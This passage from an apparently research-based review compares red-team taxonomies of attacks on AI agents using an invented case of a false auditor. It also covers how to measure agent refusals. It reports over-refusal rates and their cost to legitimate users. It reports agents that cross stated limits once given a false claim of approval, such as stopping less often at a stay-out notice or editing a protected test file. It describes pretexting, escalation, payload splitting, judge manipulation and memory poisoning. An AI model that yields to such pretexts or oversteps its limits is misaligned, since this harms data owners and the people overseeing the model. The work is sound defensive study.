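In the competition study, statements of authority appeared to increase refusals. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues and in the Cisco Talos logs, users presented their work as authorised and models usually complied. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the models still answered about 78% of the time when a student's prompt contained a statement of authority. Someone who read only those conversations would see that the models usually helped, but not that the claims had apparently made help less likely. The two harder levels of the framework and most of the logs also don't include the same requests without the claim for comparison.

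Some studies that did make a comparison still found that claims increased compliance. The age of the models may be one reason for the difference, since Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024. But models of that generation didn't always refuse. *PentestEval* (2025), a penetration testing benchmark, recorded only 6 refusals in 648 attempts to write or revise attack code, with GPT-4o among the models. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports no lasting refusals in 400 agent runs, some with GPT-4o-mini, in which the researchers presented the task as authorised testing.

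A claim of permission had the opposite effect on GPT-4o from the pattern in the competition. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents had to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice telling them to stay out. GPT-4o stopped in all five trials without a claim of permission, but in only one of five when its instructions said that the owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Code stopped every time in both versions, though Claude Code had only two trials of each. The samples are tiny, but the results make it hard to explain the conflict by newer models simply being more trusting.

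The difference between answering a question and doing a long job as an agent doesn't explain it either, because claims can also work in a single question. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), the recent model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B complied with roughly 16% of single harmful questions when they were asked plainly, 41.4% when they cited the support of an authority, and 49.4% when they misrepresented the facts. The effect of a claim depends on the model, however. In *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), a false claim to be a professional made a Qwen model much more willing to answer risky questions about eating disorders, while Google's Gemma continued to refuse.

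The content of the claim may matter more. A student who mentioned being on the "blue team" (defenders) told the model little about what the work involved. The prompts at the framework's harder levels specified what the agent could test and what it had to leave alone. These limits resemble those in the documents real testers use, and they give an agent a rule to follow. This difference in detail could explain much of the difference between the two studies' results, but neither study compared a bare claim with a detailed one on the same task. It is probably not the whole explanation, since a bare claim to own a server was often enough in the attackers' logs.

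Selection bias probably contributes too. Students may have mentioned their authority mainly when they expected a model to object, which would make the claims look more harmful than they were. The result after removing the statements suggests this was only a small part of the effect, but that test had weaknesses. Among attackers, the bias is in the opposite direction, because failed claims may have left shorter records.

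Another possibility is that a claim signals both that the task is sensitive and that somebody has approved it. The approval gives a model a reason to help if it would otherwise have refused, but if it would have done the task anyway, the signal of sensitivity can only make it more cautious. This fits the competition, where models answered most requests that included no claim, and the Qwen and GPT-4o results, where they usually refused or stopped when there was no claim. It fits less well with the students' prompts that contained attack vocabulary, which models refused more often with a claim than without one, but there were only about ten of those prompts.

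Current models also differ in how they respond to false claims of permission. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, asked three agents to repair software that could not pass its tests unless they changed a file their instructions told them to leave alone. In some runs, a message falsely claimed that the person in charge had approved the change. With or without this message, Claude Fable 5.1 never changed the file and, under the strictest instructions, always reported the problem to a human. GPT-5.6 Sol changed it in two of seven runs when it had a full set of tools, but never without the false approval. Under one set of conditions, Gemini 3.8 Flash refused outright in five of seven runs with the message, compared with two of six without it, so the message seemed to make it more suspicious. Changing a test file is not a harmful task in the usual sense, and these counts are too small to rank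 the models.

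## How red teams classify these techniques

Researchers often give the same trick different names. A false claim of approval might count as an appeal to authority in one study, misrepresentation in another and a jailbreak in a third, which makes the results hard to compare. Red teams, who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, have the same problem when they report their attacks. Several organisations have published classifications to deal with this, but they don't all sort attacks by the same criteria.

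An invented case helps to compare them. A man with a staff login falsely tells his company's office agent that he is an auditor. The agent may export customer records only for approved people. He asks which tables hold customer data, then asks for some totals, a few sample rows, and finally the whole customer table. The agent does everything he asks.

A red team could classify this case by technique (a false claim and a series of small requests) or by delivery route (the man typed the requests himself, whereas another attacker might have hidden instructions in an email). It could also use his aim (to get the records) or the impact (the company has lost control of its customers' data). Aim and impact can differ. If the agent had refused the last request, his aim would have been the same, but the company would have lost only some totals and a few rows.

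### What a classification is for

A red team can send a model thousands of prompts and still test only one kind of attack. Classifying the attacks shows the team which kinds it has left out. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed people who attacked early chatbots. One interviewee described a spreadsheet with attack methods on one axis and sensitive attributes, such as race and age, on the other. Testing each combination would show whether a model failed more often on some attributes than on others.

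Shared names also make findings easier to report and act on. According to HiddenLayer's *About the APE Taxonomy*, the company's red team uses its list of impacts and objectives to decide what counts as a successful attack, and its list of techniques to decide what to try. *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering* (Parker, Simpson and Lu, 2025) adds that grouping results by technique shows which methods a model is most vulnerable to. A developer can then adjust a filter or the model's training to address the whole group instead of blocking prompts one at a time.

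The right defence often depends on how an attack reaches the agent. If a company restricts who can edit the documents its agent reads, outsiders will find it harder to hide instructions in them, but the restriction won't affect requests that a user types directly.

The consultancy Thoughtworks found in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". But a classification can encourage the same habit if a team tries one prompt for each entry and considers it covered.

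### A classification based on interviews

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, including researchers, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. They identified 35 techniques from almost 27 hours of recordings and grouped them into 12 strategies. An earlier study by Liu and colleagues had sorted 78 prompts from a website into ten patterns, but the prompts alone couldn't show why people had chosen them.

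The techniques include "claim authority", which the researchers class as role-playing, and "escalating", which they class as persuasion. One participant described starting with a harmless question and asking for a little more each time. The false auditor uses both techniques. The researchers also sorted harms by whether the user intended them and whether they affected the user or someone else.

Much of the list is also ordinary prompt engineering, including formal language and giving examples. The participant quoted under "claim authority" wrote to the model like a professor setting an assignment because this made its answers more likely to be correct. When the researchers asked what the activity was called, six people said "prompt engineering", the most common answer. One participant said that prompt engineering gets a model to do what the user wants, while red teaming gets it to do something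 the user wants but its creators don't. A list of techniques can't show this difference because it depends on what the creators want.

Inie and colleagues define this kind of red teaming as non-malicious, based on participants' stated motives, so a fraudster could use every technique on the list without counting as a red teamer. The researchers expected particular techniques to go out of date sooner than the broader strategies, and many early prompts did stop working within weeks. But claiming authority and escalating both appear in the attackers' logs that Cisco Talos described in 2026.

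### NIST, MITRE and OWASP

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers attacks on all kinds of AI, including image classifiers. It sorts them by the type of system, the stage of its life at which the attack takes place, the attacker's goal, and the attacker's access and knowledge. For generative AI there are four goals:

- **Availability breakdown:** preventing other people from using the system.
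- **Integrity violation:** making the system fail at its intended job and serve the attacker's purpose.
- **Privacy compromise:** getting restricted information from the system or from data it can reach.
- **Misuse enablement:** getting around limits that the owner imposed, such as those meant to prevent harm to others.

The false auditor compromises privacy and needs only the ability to send requests. Direct prompting attacks like his appear under all four goals because the same technique can serve any of them. The taxonomy divides manual jailbreaks by why they are thought to work, using the two explanations that Wei and colleagues proposed: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. This division therefore depends on a hypothesis that researchers still debate. The named methods include asking the model to play a role, but they do not include lying to it about who the user is.

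MITRE, the non-profit organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue, maintains a companion catalogue called ATLAS for attacks on AI systems. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes ATLAS's tactics as the "why" of each stage of an attack and its techniques as the "how". By November 2025 ATLAS had 16 tactics and 84 techniques. The month before, MITRE had added 14 techniques and sub-techniques for attacking agents, in collaboration with the security company Zenity. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists several that fit the auditor case, including collecting data through an agent's tools and using those tools to send it out.

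ATLAS divides an attack into stages, so it can describe how the man moved from looking around the database to taking the records. MITRE has also begun writing playbooks that let defenders rehearse attacks on AI systems. The initial scenarios (MITRE, 2026) include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, which differs from an employee lying to an agent.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, instead lists the top 10 risks for language model applications. A community of practitioners chose the risks, and prompt injection is in first place. The list mixes methods, such as prompt injection, with results, such as sensitive information disclosure, so one incident can easily belong under both entries. OWASP has a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, which the reference page *MITRE ATLAS* describes as complementary to MITRE's catalogue.

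### Prompt engineering and social engineering as separate classes

The security company Palo Alto Networks classifies attacks by both impact and technique. The four impact categories are goal hijacking (redirecting the system to another task), guardrail bypass, information leakage and infrastructure attack. The company's *New Frontier of GenAI Threats* (2025) argues that impacts matter more to most practitioners because techniques keep changing.

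The techniques also fall into four classes: prompt engineering, social engineering, obfuscation and knowledge poisoning. Palo Alto Networks' short guide to the scheme defines prompt engineering as wording prompts carefully to get the desired response, and social engineering as using deceptive prompts to manipulate the model, "often by impersonating a trusted authority or exploiting psychological vulnerabilities". The first two classes overlap under these definitions because a deceptive prompt can also be carefully worded, so deception would have to be what distinguishes them.

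The full white paper, Palo Alto Networks' *Securing GenAI*, doesn't apply that boundary consistently.

| Attack | Class in the white paper | What the attacker does | Does it require deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System mode | Prompt engineering | Creates the illusion that the model is running with special permissions | Yes |
| Payload splitting | Prompt engineering | Divides a harmful instruction into innocent-looking pieces | Yes, by concealment |
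| Crescendo | Social engineering | Starts with harmless requests and escalates | Not always |
| Refusal suppression | Social engineering | Tells the model not to use the usual wording of a refusal | No |

A more generous reading, which fits many but not all of the entries, is that prompt engineering exploits how a model processes text, while social engineering resembles manipulating a person. It explains why strings of characters that confuse a model are classed as prompt engineering, and flattery and storytelling as social engineering. It doesn't explain why false permissions count as prompt engineering, or why a ban on certain phrases counts as social engineering. Automated methods of searching for a successful prompt appear in both classes.

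Some entries aren't defined by technique. "Prompt leakage", for example, is defined by what the attacker obtains, which the scheme already records as an impact. It covers inputs that trick a model into revealing its hidden instructions, and the white paper's example is a plain request for them.

The white paper also uses "prompt engineering" for legitimate work. It recommends "robust prompt engineering" as a defence and warns that attackers may steal a company's own prompt engineering. A reader who saw the term in a test report could not tell from the name whether it meant an attack, a safeguard or part of the product.

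These problems affect which tests a team would choose. The white paper links Crescendo to goal hijacking and guardrail bypass, but not to information leakage. A team that used this mapping to plan its tests for leaks might never try a series of gradually larger requests, which is how the false auditor got the customer table. The impact labels are more useful in his case. A filter that looked for known jailbreak wording would probably miss his messages, but one that scanned the output for personal data could flag the export whatever story he told. It would flag a real auditor's export too, so someone would still have to check whether the export was authorized.

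### HiddenLayer's taxonomy and its 2026 revision

HiddenLayer describes attacks at several levels. A prompt is the text, or sequence of texts, that someone sends. A technique is a pattern that recurs in many prompts, and a tactic groups techniques that exploit a similar mechanism. The objective, which is separate from the other three, is what the attacker wants from the system. Parker and colleagues intended the scheme to add detail beneath the broad entries for prompt injection in ATLAS and OWASP's list.

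The revision that Lu described in June 2026 mainly changed the objectives. The nine entries on the old list were a mix of intentions, impacts, types of failure and ways around a control. The new version groups objectives under confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that security teams traditionally protect.

| Impact | What it covers | Examples of objectives |
|---|---|---|
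| Confidentiality | Exposing data | Taking user data, revealing secrets or hidden instructions |
| Integrity | Making the system misbehave | Unauthorised tool use, changing a workflow, producing prohibited content |
| Availability | Disrupting the service | Slowing it down, running up its owner's costs |

Lu's scheme resembles NIST's, but NIST treats misuse as a fourth goal, while Lu puts prohibited content under integrity. If a model helps a criminal write a fraudulent email, that counts as misuse under NIST's scheme and as an integrity violation under Lu's. Two red teams using different schemes could therefore report very different numbers of integrity violations from the same tests.

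The revision placed its new entry for pretexting under the tactic of context manipulation. According to Lu, the attacker does not need to change the requested action, only "the story around it". This gives red teams a reason to test plainly worded requests that come with simple lies, which were common in the Cisco Talos logs and would be missed by a team looking only for strange wording.

Two other additions concern the safeguards. In refusal hijacking, the attacker tries to make the refusal supply the forbidden content. In judge manipulation, the attacker targets a second model that checks the first one's work. Both can affect a test's results as well as the system under test. A scorer may record a successful attack as a failure if the response looks like a polite refusal or if the scorer relies on a deceived judge.

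### Inferring intent from a prompt

HiddenLayer separates intent from technique because an analyst can see only the prompts and what the system does in response. MITRE ATT&CK often names its tactics after attackers' goals, such as getting into a network or taking data out. Lu thinks this suits conventional intrusions but not prompts, where the same technique can serve many goals. As a result, "tactic" means a goal in ATLAS and a mechanism in HiddenLayer's taxonomy, so people who mention tactics in a report need to specify which scheme they are using.

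HiddenLayer advises analysts to label the visible techniques first and infer the objective only when the context supports it. In the auditor case, the first request reveals little about the objective, since a new employee might also ask which tables hold customer data. By the time the man exports the whole table, his objective is clear. If the agent had refused at the start, the analyst would have had to guess or leave the objective blank. Counts of attackers' objectives are therefore likely to be more accurate for attacks that progressed far than for those that failed early.

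Even if the export succeeds, no one can tell from it why the man wanted the records. He might plan to sell them, take them to a new employer or show his manager that the controls are weak. A red team can report the weakness without knowing his motive, but an employer deciding whether to dismiss him needs to know it and will have to look for evidence outside the prompts.

Pretexting doesn't fit neatly into a scheme of observable techniques, because you can't tell from the text alone whether a claim is fabricated. A red team can apply the label reliably because it knows its own claims are false, but a monitor reading other people's messages doesn't know whether theirs are.

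One solution is to record only "unverified claim of authority" at first, and change the label to "pretexting" if someone finds that the claim is false. This would keep the visible evidence separate from the conclusion, as HiddenLayer intends. It would also let a company measure how often such claims turn out to be false, which it needs to know before treating them as a warning sign.

Parker and colleagues accepted from the start that honest prompts would sometimes match their techniques and that malicious ones might match none. If the man had asked for the customer table without explanation and the agent had handed it over, the company would have suffered the same loss, but an analyst would have had no technique to record.

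### The auditor case under each scheme

The table applies each scheme to the case, including the one that Mia and colleagues designed for agents. Some of the placements are debatable.

| Scheme | Technique | Route of delivery | Aim or impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues at NIST | Direct prompting attack | The user's own requests | Privacy compromise |
| ATLAS, from MITRE | Jailbreak, then use of the agent's tools | No separate heading | Exfiltration (taking data out) |
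| OWASP's list for language models | Prompt injection, if read broadly | No separate heading | Sensitive information disclosure |
| HiddenLayer | Pretexting and Crescendo | No separate heading | Confidentiality, through taking user data |
| Palo Alto Networks | Social engineering, through persuasion and Crescendo | Direct | Information leakage |
| Inie and colleagues | Claiming authority and escalating | No separate heading | Intended harm to others |
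| Mia and colleagues | Attack on the interaction between user and agent | Direct user prompt | Data exfiltration |

The schemes largely agree on how to classify the result, since nearly all have a category for lost data. They differ most in how they classify the lie. HiddenLayer has a specific entry for it. Palo Alto's short guide gives impersonating an authority as an example of social engineering, but the white paper's table has no entry with that name, so "persuasion" is the closest match. Inie and colleagues class claims of authority as role-playing, alongside invented characters. But someone can ask a model to play a character without needing it to believe anything false, while the man needs the agent to believe that he is an auditor. A developer who read that a model resists "role-play" would need to check whether the tests included lies of this kind.

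The same name can also cover different methods. Vassilev and colleagues use "payload splitting" to mean breaking sensitive words into fragments, while Palo Alto Networks uses it to mean spreading an instruction over several inputs that the model puts back together. Both differ from task splitting, which divides a job into complete requests. A filter that reassembled fragments of text might stop both kinds of payload splitting but would not stop task splitting.

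The case is a jailbreak under Vassilev and colleagues' definition, but under Mia and colleagues' definition it is one only if the rule about approved people counts as an explicit safety policy. Their study would not cover the same conversation if the company had merely assumed that staff wouldn't export the table.

### Why one prompt has several labels

Technique labels often describe different features of the same prompt. The man's claim to be an auditor gives a reason for his requests, while escalation concerns their order. He could also have written in a formal style or said that the matter was urgent, and each would have added another label. Parker and colleagues note that a technique may apply to part of a prompt or to all of it. Palo Alto Networks warns that combining techniques can make them more effective and harder to detect.

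In other cases, an attack gets more than one label because the definitions overlap. A false claim to be an auditor might count as both persuasion and a hypothetical scenario, even though the attacker has done only one thing. An analyst who counted both as separate techniques would make the attack look more elaborate than it was.

Combinations also make full coverage impractical. The white paper's table has 35 entries, which make 595 possible pairs and 6,545 possible groups of three. A red team that tests each entry separately has tested none of these combinations. Many would make no sense, but the classification gives little help in deciding which ones to try.

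Statistics based on labels need similar care. Suppose 60 of 100 successful prompts contain a pretext and 70 use escalation. The figures add up to more than 100 because at least 30 prompts do both. They don't show that escalation works better than pretexting, since the red team may have used it more often. They also don't show which technique mattered in the prompts that combined them. To find that out, the team would have to remove one technique at a time and test the prompts again.

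### What the schemes miss in long agent tasks

Most of these schemes developed around prompts and answers. The NIST taxonomy has a short section on agents, and in 2025 Vassilev and colleagues described security research on agents as still in its early stages. Mia and colleagues instead classify an agent's whole run, including its plans, memory, tool use and messages to other agents. They also record an attack's entry point separately from its intended result.

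One of their experiments showed that an agent can plan something unsafe and still give a safe final answer. They attacked the planning step of an agent whose final answers came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model. The attack raised the share of unsafe plans from 26% to 91%, but the share of harmful final answers fell from 13% to 12%. When the researchers added a defence that checks the answer, harmful answers fell to zero, but 94% of the plans were still unsafe.

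Techniques are also harder to classify when a job is split across sessions. HiddenLayer allows a "prompt" to be a sequence of inputs, which covers the false auditor because he made all his requests in one conversation. In the GTG-1002 campaign, separate agents received tasks that looked legitimate on their own. An analyst would have to discover that the tasks belonged together before applying a label such as escalation or task splitting, and no list of techniques explains how to make that connection.

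An agent's memory makes pretexts harder to count. The fraudster in the Cisco Talos logs stored a false claim of permission once, and the agent read it at the start of every later session. ATLAS calls this technique AI agent context poisoning, and Zenity helped to write the entry. But one red team might record a single pretext and another one per session, so their totals could differ a hundredfold.

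The schemes also tend to describe harm to the AI system and its owner. This suits the auditor case, where the company owns both the agent and the records, but it suits GTG-1002 less well because the stolen data belonged to other organisations. In HiddenLayer's taxonomy, help with such an attack would count as prohibited content and therefore as a violation of the AI system's integrity, although the victims' loss was one of confidentiality. NIST's misuse category fits better because it covers limits meant to protect other people, but it deliberately doesn't distinguish between kinds of misuse. A provider that wanted to know how much damage its agents had done would need to record the victims' losses separately.

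Finally, two incidents can have the same labels under every scheme in the table and need different repairs. One office agent might have had access to the list of approved people but failed to check the man's claim against it, so its company needs an agent that uses the list. Another might have had no access to the list, so its company needs to connect the agent to it.

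## Measuring whether an agent's refusals hold

To measure how well an agent refuses, a red team gives it tasks for which the right response is already settled. The agent's policy forbids some of the tasks and permits the rest, and a good test includes permitted tasks that look suspicious. The team can then count four outcomes: forbidden tasks refused, forbidden tasks carried out, permitted tasks refused, and permitted tasks carried out.

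| Measure | What the tester counts | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Forbidden tasks that the agent declines | High |
| Completion | Forbidden tasks that the agent finishes | Low |
| Partial help | Forbidden tasks in which the agent does something useful to an attacker and then refuses | Low |
| Over-refusal | Permitted tasks that the agent declines | Low |

A chatbot that doesn't refuse a question has usually answered it, so refusal and completion are nearly opposites. An agent given a forbidden task may neither refuse nor complete it, as in these invented results for two agents given 100 such tasks each.

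| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused before doing anything harmful | 80 | 50 |
| Refused after giving some harmful help | 0 | 40 |
| Tried and failed | 0 | 5 |
| Finished the task | 20 | 5 |

Agent B has a higher refusal rate than Agent A (90% against 80%) and finishes only a quarter as many forbidden tasks. But it gives an attacker something useful in at least 45 tasks, compared with 20 for Agent A. Which agent is more dangerous depends on the task. A half-finished fraudulent email campaign may be worthless if the agent never sends the emails. But in the Cisco Talos logs, an operator who wanted attack software already had the basic tool when the model began to object.

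In the five failed attempts, Agent B was willing to do the tasks but lacked the skill, so a more capable successor with the same refusal training might complete them. A tester who counted only completions would then think the successor was less cautious than Agent B.

Anthropic measures willingness and ability separately in its test of covert influence campaigns, where an agent runs fake accounts on simulated social media. In July 2026, it reported that the fully trained models refused to take part. To measure ability, it used "helpful-only" versions with reduced safety training. In a campaign to discourage voting, the helpful-only Claude Sonnet 5 scored 18.5 out of 32 and the helpful-only Claude Opus 5 scored 23.5. Both fully trained models refused, but anyone who got past their refusals would get more capable help from Opus 5.

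A refusal can also contain partial help. In one of the election tests for Claude Mythos 5.1, a user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with fabricated identities. The model declined every time, but Anthropic noted that it described how to put such a list together, which might save the user some work. A scorer who recorded only whether the model produced the list would have missed this help.

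None of the four measures shows whether an agent still refuses a task when the user presents it differently. To find that out, a tester has to compare plain and disguised versions of the same forbidden tasks. If an agent refuses 90 of 100 plain tasks, and still refuses 60 of those 90 when they are disguised, then two-thirds of its refusals held. The calculation leaves out the ten tasks that the agent accepted in plain form.

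### AgentHarm and its successors

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) was an early benchmark for agents that receive malicious requests from their users. It has 110 tasks, or 440 with variations in wording, in 11 categories of harm that include fraud, cybercrime and harassment. The agents use simulated tools, so complying causes no real harm. The benchmark measures whether an agent refuses and how much of each task it completes.

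Leading models of the time carried out many of the tasks without any jailbreak. A simple template adapted from chatbot jailbreaks made them comply more often, and they remained competent enough to finish tasks with several steps. Their competence mattered because a jailbreak might have confused them so badly that their help was useless.

The requests in AgentHarm are openly malicious, so a model can do well by recognising harm in the wording. Later benchmarks cover cases where the wording isn't enough to identify harm, such as SudoBench's paired office tasks and the split jobs that Pramod and colleagues used to test monitors. The security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, which had both worked on AgentHarm, built the Agent Red Teaming benchmark for prompt injection. Developers now also run their own tests of malicious use before releasing a model.

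### Developers' tests of malicious use

Anthropic tests its models as coding agents with 61 malicious requests, such as for malware or hidden monitoring software, and 61 permitted ones, such as scanning a network or testing a website for weaknesses. Each model gets the usual Claude Code tools and instructions and attempts every request ten times. A second test, for agents that operate a computer through its screen or command line, has 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. The results below are from September 2026, without the classifiers and other safeguards that Anthropic adds in production.

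| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted security requests completed | Malicious computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |

Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious coding requests and the most malicious computer tasks, so its results don't reflect a general tendency to refuse or comply. Anthropic found that the model's improvement over Opus 4.8 on computer tasks came mostly from refusing more requests to compile information about private individuals or to produce fraudulent documents. A company choosing a model for one kind of work would learn little from the model's refusal rate on the other.

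Small differences in the table may be due to chance. A tester learns less from ten runs of one prompt than from single runs of ten different prompts. If a model always refused some prompts and never refused others, its score would depend on just 61 results, one per prompt, and a score of 90% would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points either way. The gap of 0.4 points between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 on coding requests is far too small to show that either model is safer.

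Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after these figures, went further in the same direction as Opus 5. Anthropic reports that, without production safeguards, it helped with permitted security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison and refused malicious requests least often. That could be a reasonable design if the classifiers catch what the model lets through, but it makes the product depend more on them.

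According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is again Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. Testing the model alone would therefore also understate how often Fable 5.2's users are blocked.

### Results with added safeguards

For some chat tests, Anthropic publishes results both for the model alone and for its claude.ai service, where the model also receives standing safety instructions. On requests that could encourage disordered eating, Fable 5.1 answered safely 95.7% of the time alone and 99.4% on claude.ai, which is about 86% fewer unsafe answers. Sonnet 5 rose from 97.1% to 99.6%. Over-refusal stayed at zero for Fable 5.1 and rose from 0.09% to 0.31% for Sonnet 5. These tests put single questions to a chatbot, so they don't show how much the same instructions would help an agent.

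Classifiers can make a much larger difference. In SecureBio's tests of the early GPT-6.2 Astra, they raised the share of requests stopped from 2.1% to 100%. But a classifier's block rate can apply to just one technique. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked a jailbreak "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers only the technique that had prompted US export controls, and an attacker using a different one might succeed much more than 1% of the time.

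A fair comparison of two models requires testing both with the same safeguards or both with none. Testers should leave the safeguards on to measure what an attacker could achieve, and turn them off to find out whether the model would still refuse if a classifier failed.

### The cost of refusing more

When Sonnet 5 came out, Anthropic reported that it refused 92.4% of malicious coding requests, up from 76.6% for Sonnet 4.6, so about two-thirds fewer got through. Sonnet 5 also refused more permitted requests, which was the main reason its success rate on them fell from 97.3% to 91.6%, roughly tripling the failure rate.

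Those percentages don't show how many people each change would affect, because legitimate users far outnumber attackers. Suppose an agent receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. It refuses 90% of the malicious requests, or 90, and 2% of the 99,900 legitimate ones, or 1,998. The share of its refusals that hit a malicious request is then

90 / (90 + 1,998) ≈ 4.3%

The agent refuses 90% of malicious requests and accepts 98% of legitimate ones, but malicious requests are so rare that about 96% of its refusals are mistakes. A single refusal is therefore poor grounds for suspending an account, even with a likelihood ratio of 45.

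Refusing every malicious request would raise the 4.3% only to 4.8%, while halving over-refusal to 1% would nearly double it, to 8.3%. A provider that wants to use refusals as warning signs will usually gain more by refusing fewer legitimate requests.

By the same calculation, if all 100,000 requests resembled those in Anthropic's coding test, Sonnet 5 would stop about 16 more malicious requests than Sonnet 4.6 but fail on about 5,800 more legitimate ones. Most real requests are less suspicious than those in the test, so the actual number of mistakes should be lower. Whether the change is worthwhile also depends on how much harm the extra refusals prevent. Sixteen could justify a lot of inconvenience if each prevented an attack on a hospital, but not if the attackers could easily find the same code elsewhere.

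### Old models with new scores

The published trade-off for Sonnet 5 may also be partly due to how Anthropic ran the test. The company has repeatedly updated its coding evaluation and published new scores for older models. Each cell in the table shows the share of malicious requests refused, followed by the share of permitted requests completed.

| Model | Published in June 2026 | Published in July 2026 | Published in September 2026 |
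|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.2% / 94.8% | 89.4% / 99.8% | Not included |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not included | 89.0% / 99.8% | 83.6% / 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.4% / 91.6% | 92.4% / 91.6% | 90.7% / 96.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.3% / 99.6% | 90.3% / 99.6% | 90.7% / 99.0% |

Opus 4.8 appeared to refuse malicious requests more reliably than Sonnet 5 in June but less reliably in July, although Sonnet 5's score hadn't changed. Opus 5's score then fell by more than five points between July and September. Changes this large exceed many of the differences between models, so scores from different system cards can't be compared reliably.

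For Sonnet 5, the update cut failures on permitted requests from 8.5% to 3.1%, close to Sonnet 4.6's 2.7% in June. If the two scores are comparable, this would reduce the 5,800 additional failures in the example to about 430. But the September results don't include Sonnet 4.6, whose score might also have improved. Sonnet 5 probably does refuse too much compared with its predecessor, as Anthropic's description suggests, but the later figures don't show by how much.

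Automated judges are another source of error. Reading thousands of long agent runs by hand is expensive, so testers often use a program or another model to decide whether an agent refused. If the judge is wrong 5% of the time, whatever the agent did, an agent that refuses 90% of forbidden tasks will score 86%, and one that refuses all of them will score 95%. When an agent refuses nearly every task, most of the failures recorded are the judge's mistakes, so the tester can't tell an excellent agent from a perfect one.

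A judge's errors may also favour one model over another. If the judge counts warnings as refusals, as the program in the competition study sometimes did, a model that often gives warnings will look more restrictive than it is. Testers can check for this by hand-scoring a random sample of each model's complete runs.

### Tests that miss pretexts

On the September coding test, Mythos 5.1 refused more malicious requests than Opus 5. In a broader automated audit, however, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse and accepted "unverifiable claims of authorization" somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. An attacker who claimed to own the target might therefore have more success with Mythos 5.1.

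Similarly, Sonnet 5 refused far more malicious coding requests than Sonnet 4.6, but in the election tests Anthropic found it was sometimes more receptive to a sympathetic explanation, such as authorised red-teaming. Anthropic observed this when reading the results and gave no rate. The answers it reviewed gave no meaningful help with anything harmful. Both cases suggest that a refusal rate on one set of requests is an unreliable predictor of how a model will respond to pretexts.

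Pressure over several messages can matter as much as a false claim. In the election tests, Opus 5 declined all 300 forbidden requests sent as single messages. Anthropic also ran 120 longer conversations, built from 12 scenarios, in which a simulated user escalated step by step. Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of these (±4 points). The scenarios differed from the single requests, so escalation may not explain the whole gap, but the results show that a model can refuse every forbidden single message in a test and still fail in longer conversations.

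### Attackers who keep trying

Most refusal rates describe what happens on an average attempt, so they understate what repeated attempts can achieve. For an agent with a refusal rate of 98%, the earlier formula for independent attempts gives an attacker who tries 50 times a chance of success of

1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 64%

An attacker with a script could make that many attempts in minutes if nobody intervened.

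Real attempts are usually not independent, and results from the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark show how much this can matter. Gray Swan built the benchmark with government institutes and developers, and it contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The attacks come from someone other than the user, but the same arithmetic applies. The figures below are from Anthropic, except for the last column, which is calculated from the single-attempt figure by assuming that attempts are independent.

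| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Repeated attempts helped the attacker against all three models, but less than they would have if the attempts were independent. One likely reason is that a model may be vulnerable in some scenarios and almost immune in others, so 15 attempts at a hard scenario achieve little. The 64% in the example could therefore be too high for a fixed list of attacks.

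The measured success rate of attacks could also be too low, because a person can change approach after a failure, as the hacker in the Mexican government case did, and a benchmark that draws attacks from a list can't. Anthropic supplements such a list with tests in which human or automated testers adapt to the model, and warns that a fixed set of known attacks can create a "false sense of security". Even these testers usually stop when their budget runs out, while a determined attacker may continue for weeks.

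An average refusal rate doesn't show how much an attacker could gain by repeating a refused prompt. Suppose a tester tries each of 61 malicious prompts ten times, and the model refuses 90% of the time. It might always comply with about six of the prompts and always refuse the others, so repeating a refused prompt would gain nothing. Or it might comply with each prompt 10% of the time, so an attacker who tried any prompt ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Publishing the share of prompts on which the model complied at least once would distinguish the two cases.

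### Tests that models outgrow

A benchmark stops being informative once models score close to the maximum. Claude models scored that high on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark for several releases, and Anthropic replaced it with the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. The tests of influence campaigns went out of date faster. Anthropic made them harder for Opus 5 in July 2026, and by September the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on the two scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the test could no longer clearly distinguish models near its threshold for concern.

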